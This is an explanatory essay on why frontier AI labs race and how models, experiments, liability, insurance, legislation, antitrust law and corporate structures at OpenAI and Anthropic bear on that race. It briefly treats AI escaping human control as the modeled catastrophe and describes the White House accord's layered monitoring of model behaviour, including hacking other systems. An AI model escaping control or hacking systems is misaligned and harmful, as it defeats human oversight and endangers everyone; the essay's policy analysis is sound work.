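How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs have to count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every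 reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

### What would slow the race in Gan's model

More safety research alone reduces risk less than one might hope. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety, racing labs raise their capability research to 75% by taking compute from customers, and the risk falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk falls to 4.1%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

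One lab's restraint also achieves little. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a lab that can credibly commit to caution, because in their model its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. For small changes around the baseline, rivals don't respond, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

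In its ideal form, open publication would remove the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would bear all the danger it adds. The hurdle would then fall back to *r*, as under a common rule. Gan admits that real publication comes late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. In the model, the catastrophe is AI escaping control. This leaves out people who might use published findings to build weapons, which is a serious omission when evaluating a proposal for open publication.

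### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs describe an assumed scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest accounts for 44% of that smaller gap on average.

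Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and then chooses κ, the strength of the contest, to produce that behaviour. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong.

For some inputs, no value of κ fits. The fit fails if a full-speed takeoff would take less than about 13 months, because a lab whose rivals put 50% into research would then do better by either racing at the maximum or nearly stopping. If κ keeps its original value, labs in this case race at the maximum. The fit also fails if a year's pause at the start would still leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from running existing systems rather than training stronger ones. Finally, it fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because a month of delay is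 then worth so little that labs would go past 50% even with no prize to win. These failures don't show that competition is harmless, but the last one means that competition may not be what drives the speed at the risk levels most surveyed researchers give.

The labs in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. The business case for safety depends on customers demanding it, so the model can't show whether that demand would offset the pressure to race.

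### What people do in a race

There is little evidence on actual behaviour. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

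Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

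The clearest pattern, from an unplanned analysis, was that participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen Safe. In another version, the effect was not statistically significant, and it changed direction after a participant's own Unsafe move.

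The experiment suggests that people match a rival's risk-taking, which would fit a race in which each side's risk-taking encourages the other's. But every participant had a rival, so it can't show how much risk-taking competition adds. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas the race models depend on a disaster that hits everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may behave differently from a board with billions at stake.

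### Whether investors leave room for caution

Some critics of the labs think that pressure from investors would produce much the same result as pressure from rivals. Staying at the frontier takes so much compute that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it. They will hesitate to fund a lab that might withhold a finished model for the public good when they could fund a competitor that wouldn't. A cautious lab then has to act like a profit-maximiser or lose its funding and drop out. The critics conclude that only profit-maximisers will remain at the frontier, regardless of their founders' intentions or their charters.

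The usual example of investors' power over an AI company is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he was back within days. But most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave with him, so the episode shows the power of employees as well as investors.

The argument is strongest for a lab that needs to raise money soon. Anthropic's cash reserves should let it disappoint investors for a while, but it can't meet its long-term spending commitments without growing revenue or willing funders. Investors funded Anthropic even though it is a public benefit corporation, so a stated public purpose doesn't deter them, perhaps because they expect it never to cost them much. Critics accept that the safe choice is often also the profitable one, and that technical safety research can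 do well inside a lab, but they worry about the cases where profit and safety conflict.

### Does being first pay?

All of these models apply only if arriving first is worth something. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rivalry between states, argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people assume, since the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. The same doubt applies to companies. Rivals can copy a leader's methods cheaply, and customers who switch to a better AI model can switch again three months later.

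Gan's results are very sensitive to how much a head start counts. If it counts for half as much, labs cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they put the maximum share of compute into capability research, and the risk rises to 81%. If Mowshowitz is right about why Anthropic's growth slowed, labs that fall behind lose money quickly. That is evidence that staying ahead is rewarded, but not that there is one permanent prize. Labs may still believe in such a prize, and the race depends on what they believe.

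### Does safety slow a lab down?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is also about states, assumes that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. This assumption is false for safety work that also improves the product, such as training on human feedback. If all safety work were like that, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would have no reason to skimp on it.

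In Gan's model, though, safety research takes only a twentieth of the compute, so labs would gain little by dropping it. Waiting is the precaution that sets them back most, since no product improvement makes up for releasing a model a year late. Better safety research even encourages labs to go faster. If it became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, bringing the risk back up to 66%.

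### Do labs fear their own ruin?

Ord argues in *AI races*, an unpublished paper, that companies are unlikely to race all the way to very low safety, because a lab that cuts its safety work may cause a catastrophe that would destroy it too. He adds that labs have better options than racing, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish safety research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If ruin hits every player no matter who causes it, the loss appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out. That is true of the danger a lab's rivals create, which the lab faces whether or not it races, but not of the danger the lab adds itself. In the three-lab example, the lab counted the 3 it added, and the prize outweighed it.

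So fear limits the race without preventing it. If speeding up in that example added 5 points of risk instead of 3, each lab would lose 5 to gain 4, and none would speed up. At anything below 4 points, the race continues, and if three labs each add 3.9 points, each loses almost 12. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern: racing collapses only once the hazard is high enough. But this works only if labs recognise that the hazard is high, and a lab that is optimistic about its own precautions will judge it to be lower.

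Outsiders can't easily tell how much the labs fear the dangers of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a safety index from summer 2025 in which none of seven companies scored above a D for planning against existential risks. The grades are more than a year old, and they are consistent with companies either not believing in the danger or believing in it and feeling unable to slow down.

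The public statements of 2026 fit the second reading somewhat better. The heads of several competing labs have backed the idea of pacing the frontier, and more than 1,300 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but the labs kept racing. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because they relieve the pressure to keep up. In the three-lab example, a rule that kept everyone slow would save each lab 9, so a lab could sincerely ask for that rule and still speed up until it took effect.

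## Changing the incentives by law, liability and insurance

In the example of the three racing labs, a lab that sped up gained 4 from the prize and lost 3 to the added danger, for a net gain of 1. A penalty of 2 for speeding up, applied to all three, would turn that into a net loss of 1. No lab would then speed up, even though all three would still be trying to make as much money as they could. None would pay the penalty, and each would avoid an expected loss of 9.

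People who hold this third position think profit and safety can coexist as long as unsafe conduct is expensive for every lab. They disagree about whether courts, insurers or legislators should make it expensive. Courts can award damages after an accident, insurers can charge riskier labs higher premiums beforehand, and legislators can impose limits whether or not anyone has been harmed.

### Making labs pay for harm

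Liability law makes whoever causes harm compensate the victims. In an earlier example, a safety measure cost a lab 10 and prevented expected harm of 8 to customers and 30 to outsiders. The lab declined because customers would pay only 8. If the outsiders could sue, the lab would have to count their losses too. It needs only another 2 to cover the cost, so it would go ahead even if outsiders could expect to recover just a fifteenth of their losses.

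Liability also spares the government from deciding in advance which precautions work, as it must when it writes detailed rules. The lab, which knows its own systems best, can look for the cheapest way to avoid paying damages.

AI companies already face large claims. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for pirating half a million books. That was more than the company's revenue for the quarter. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives.

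Unlike the authors, who knew which company had copied their books, a fraud victim may never find out which model wrote the message. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that courts would hold developers liable for harm that arises when many AI agents interact, because it would be hard to show who caused it. Trout also points out that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying records of its negligence.

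### When the damage exceeds the company

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how this affects incentives. Let *x* be the cost of a company's precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given those precautions, and *L* the loss if one happens. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can't pay more than *y*, so if it cares only about its average outcome, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Someone with $30,000 therefore treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

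Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, the world would gain $80 billion on net, but the firm would lose $10 billion by paying for it. The firm has even less incentive to pay for precautions that only limit the damage. Cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the world $80 billion in expectation but save the firm nothing, since it would be bankrupt either way.

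The firm in this example is about as large as the leading labs. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Victims might collect much less, because a lab's value is largely expected profits that a disaster would wipe out. But the owners would still lose that value, so their incentive to avoid a disaster doesn't depend on how much the victims collect.

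The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a precaution costs the firm $8 billion and halves the 1% risk. Under strict liability, the firm declines the precaution because it would reduce its expected loss by only $5 billion. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as due care, the firm takes it, because spending $8 billion and owing nothing is better than an expected loss of $10 billion. Shavell found that negligence can therefore produce proper care even when a company's assets fall short of the harm.

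That result requires courts to know what due care is. Trout argues that in practice courts compare a company with the rest of its industry, so labs can keep their liability low by keeping common standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. That seems right for moderate accidents, since labs know far more than judges about which precautions are possible. But even under strict liability, a firm would ignore nine-tenths of the harm from a $10 trillion accident when deciding how much care to take.

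Trout also concludes, with some surprise, that judgment-proofness isn't the main reason large AI companies take too little care. But the test is whether a company could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that, and by autumn 2026 so could Anthropic. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't, because the race matters more to them. This is an intuition, though a plausible one. It is also compatible with Shavell's result, since a lab that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay for the worst accidents, and no court would be left to hear a claim after human extinction.

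### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers want fewer accidents because they pay for them, but insured companies have less reason to prevent them, which economists call moral hazard. Shavell found that the outcome depends on whether the insurer can observe a company's precautions and adjust the premium to match. An insurer can easily check that a factory has installed a safety device, but it has more trouble judging how well a power company trains its reactor operators. Much of an AI lab's safety work, such as how hard it looks for dangerous behaviour in a new model, is probably closer to the second case.

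Trout breaks the question into two parts. Insurance can reduce harm only if uninsured companies take too little care in the first place, for reasons their insurers don't share. Insurers must then put enough effort into prevention to outweigh the moral hazard. They tend to do so under these conditions:

- The policy is large and covers catastrophes, so the insurer can't afford to wait for accidents and learn from them.
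- Liability is clear and strict, which makes preventing harm a better investment than hiring lawyers.
- The insurer specialises in one industry, ideally as a mutual, meaning that the companies it insures also own it.
- The insurer has few competitors, because a rival can poach a customer after someone else has paid to make it safer.

American Nuclear Insurers comes close to this ideal. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for catastrophic leaks seems to have made companies more careful, while cover for small, frequent pollution had a weak effect or made things worse. The clearest failure is in cybersecurity, where some insurers have reduced their losses by hiring lawyers who conceal damaging information.

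Frontier AI meets the first part of Trout's test. Labs are racing, their founders tend to be optimists, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals. The case is weaker for ordinary product errors, because customers already punish those. Frontier AI meets the second part only if the government steps in. Existing insurance policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a lab might buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, and that cover would become unavailable much beyond $500 million.

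Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require the few companies at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. They couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. Policymakers would encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer and, if that failed, would force insurers to offer joint cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which stands to gain from such proposals, although it didn't fund the research.

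The insurance mandate would barely change what a firm pays for the risk it creates. In the trillion-dollar example, suppose insurance covered the first $20 billion of harm beyond what the firm could pay. A fair premium for a 1% risk would be $200 million, compared with the $90 billion of expected harm that the firm ignores. Insurers couldn't close that gap by selling more cover, because all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion. The benefit would have to come from inspections and from insurers' power to refuse cover to labs that fail them.

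Trout has suggested that a government act as insurer of last resort, covering damages beyond what a lab can pay and charging each lab a premium that reflects its risk. In the example, a fair premium for the $9 trillion the firm can't pay would be $90 billion, which closes the gap exactly but is more than Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter pace. If the true risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the premium would be $9 billion, and nobody can currently tell those two cases apart with much confidence.

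### What insurers sell now

Insurers have mostly been retreating from AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Standard wording for such exclusions appeared in January 2026. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found the exclusions spreading through professional liability policies as well.

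Insurers worry most about a fault in one widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once, which they can't price. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. Insurance works by pooling losses that are mostly independent, and losses stop being independent when thousands of customers rely on a few labs' models.

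New products are filling some of the gap. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for small American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some losses now have explicit cover, while others fall under older policies that don't mention AI, which leaves room for dispute. So insurance is developing fastest for businesses that use AI, and much more slowly for catastrophes that a lab might cause.

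*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. It also recommends that governments license independent bodies to verify AI companies' safety. This verification is important because a free backstop would give labs one more reason to ignore the largest losses.

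### The petition and the accord

Liability and insurance make risky development more expensive but let each lab decide how to respond, whereas a common rule requires every lab to comply. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. A common rule would need such tools. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The petition doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

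The petition's reason for involving governments is that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down by itself, according to the text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle with the same structure as the three-lab example.

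A lab can still slow down alone, but it gives up a lot by doing so. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison altogether. In a statement in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving argues that the danger is already great enough to make stopping rational for a single lab, and that one lab's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. In the three-lab example, Irving's view means that each lab adds more than 4 points of risk. The signatories who keep working on stronger models either think the danger is lower or value the prize more.

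The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent auditor checks them again. Fourth, a committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

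The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, so in the three-lab example the penalty for speeding up would be zero. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Gan expects the audits to leave the labs' speed unchanged. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

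It could still matter in court, because six leading companies have now put in writing what good practice includes. If Trout is right that judges measure negligence against industry practice, a lab that skipped the outside audit and then caused an accident would find that omission harder to defend.

### What the statutes require

The first American laws on frontier AI mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in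 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fines are also for failing to publish or report, so they don't rise with the danger a model poses. These laws probably have more influence through the information they make companies disclose, which investors, insurers and injured people can use.

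Europe's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a lab would take in $68 billion over a full year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, or 11 days' sales. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing lab would pay less. A lab might accept such a fine if it expected to gain a month's lead. The Commission can also restrict access to the European market, which a lab would find much harder to accept.

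Amodei now favours powers of that kind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the three state laws as steps towards transparency and argues that the risks now justify binding rules like those for aircraft. Under this proposal, outside testers would examine models above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block any model that failed, which would remove the reward for releasing an unsafe model, whereas a fine would only reduce it.

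*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

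Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule because it could regulate the speed of research inside a lab, while the other two mostly control which models come to market. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's racing scenario.

### Why labs can't simply agree

Competition law makes it hard for labs to sign a contract to slow the race, even if they would all gain from it. The law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually exist to keep prices up. A joint pause would keep prices up whatever the labs intended, because no lab would have to cut its prices in response to a rival's new model. Customers would also wait longer for better models. A regulator would struggle to tell whether the contract was a safety measure or a cartel.

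Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of an investigation may deter labs from cooperating, even where the law would allow it. The legal risks depend on the form of cooperation. When labs test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, or tell each other about accidents, the main legal worry is that they might exchange commercially sensitive information. An agreement to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold would do the most to slow a race, but it restricts output directly.

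Until 2024, American competition authorities had joint guidelines acknowledging that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked for guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead proposes clearer guidance and legal protection for specific kinds of cooperation, based on existing arrangements for joint research.

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, has a more ambitious plan, which thezvi's post on pacing also reprints. It is modeled on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and shield the companies from antitrust claims. The labs would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. The exemption would have to be narrow, since labs that meet to discuss delays could easily discuss prices too. A law that limited every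 lab directly would avoid this problem, because the labs would not need to make an agreement with each other.

### Capture, foreign rivals and lost benefits

Economists have long worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. A rich lab can afford audits that would ruin a small one, and it can lobby for weak rules or rules that suit its own methods. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), partly because the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite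 that part.

Size thresholds like New York's protect small companies from the cost of compliance, but they don't stop large ones from shaping the rules. Rules can also fail without regulatory capture, because regulators know too little. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own safety policy, and warns that requirements of little value can take up 95% of the compliance work. This is an argument for liability, which lets the lab choose its precautions, but the argument is much weaker for catastrophes, where liability works worst.

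The objection about foreign rivals is that American rules would give the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap, according to Axios. How much this matters depends on how far ahead American labs are. If they are six months ahead, they can jointly devote up to six months to safety and still be first, but a longer delay needs Chinese cooperation. Amodei would extend the lead by denying China advanced chips, while democracies form a coalition with common safety standards that other countries could join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes an agreement to halt dangerous advances everywhere. Hammond would solve the problem at home before dealing with China. The first two plans conflict to some extent, because a country that expects to be denied chips has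 less reason to trust an agreement on limits.

Delay also harms everyone who would have benefited from better AI sooner, including patients waiting for new drugs. It could hurt savers too, because Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Supporters of pacing reply that they want to keep most of these benefits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the petition, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications.

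Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose better AI is worth $1 trillion a year to the public, so a month's delay costs about $83 billion. If the delay eliminated a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, it would prevent $100 billion in expected harm, more than it cost. If it only halved that risk, it would prevent $50 billion, less than it cost. If the risk started at 5%, halving it would prevent $250 billion, about three times the cost of the delay.

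## What AI companies have done when safety cost money

A delay can do the public more good than harm and still lose money for the lab that accepts it. How labs act in that situation tests all three positions. If the market rewards safety, labs should make careful choices fairly often and profit from them. If competition overrides safety, they should keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones. If law matters most, they should become careful mainly when a court or regulator threatens them.

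The same three questions can apply to every company: was the choice costly, did the company stick to it, and would a firm that cared only about profit have made it too? The last is the hardest to answer, because a precaution that costs $1 billion is still profitable if it brings in $1.2 billion through customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. The best clue is often what rivals did in the same position.

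### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that directors of such corporations must weigh shareholders' returns, the public purpose, and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. This gives directors legal room to turn down a profitable but dangerous product.

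It is much harder to force them to. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when 2% was about $19 billion, so its listing in November lowered the threshold to $2 million. But someone harmed by a careless lab still can't sue on this ground without owning shares, and courts will accept almost any balance chosen by informed directors with no conflict of interest.

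Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

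### OpenAI's three forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to satisfy but couldn't raise money by selling shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which OpenAI's founders thought was possible.

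The nonprofit's board also kept the power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors got him reinstated within days. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that argues the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left.

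In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director. Its safety committee can stop a release. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which lets directors weigh profit even in those decisions.

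Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains anyone much, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman chose that board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it lowered the price of shares in a future sale.

Fried and Reiter found only one other company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, with guardians who could overrule investors for the sake of a mission. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli partner, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the next few months, though the dispute probably didn't cause the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights. Two cases are too few to generalise from safely, but in both the guardians lost the first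 time they imposed a large cost.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office at the time of the October filing: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given their backgrounds.

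The Trust has hardly used its majority so far. Kingston, a business ethicist, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when a new appointment gave the Trust four of the seven directors. One of the four resigned in May. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the seat was still empty in October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break most ties.

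The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and can then try to stop them through its directors. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so trustees don't vote on whether to release a model.

Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried likes this "kill switch" because guardians who fear dismissal won't go too far. The same fear would also make them hesitate when caution would cost investors a great deal, which is the case that matters most for safety. Outsiders also couldn't check how the switch worked. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Days before the filing, a Wall Street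 Journal report carried by Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also criticized the secrecy.

The listing gave the founders the strongest position. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If most of the founders can't agree, that share's votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Public shareholders can't do so alone, because they never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote.

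The argument that investors will force out a cautious management is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies, because its founders can ignore a shareholder revolt. The founders still have financial motives. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. Employees have shares too, and a falling price would make recruitment harder.

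### What the prospectus leaves open

Anthropic's IPO prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One is that Anthropic's models may advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights another, that the company's views on safety may provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the disclosures all concern risks to shareholders, and wants a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus exists to protect investors, so Anthropic isn't at fault for leaving out the risks to the public, but no other document covers them.

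The filing is vaguer about what Anthropic would give up. Experts quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think it leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who may pause a release, and that investors should ask whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

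Mowshowitz noticed two passages about the race in what Anthropic told investors. In one, the company said it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but that slowing frontier development had to involve the whole industry. In the other, it described using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

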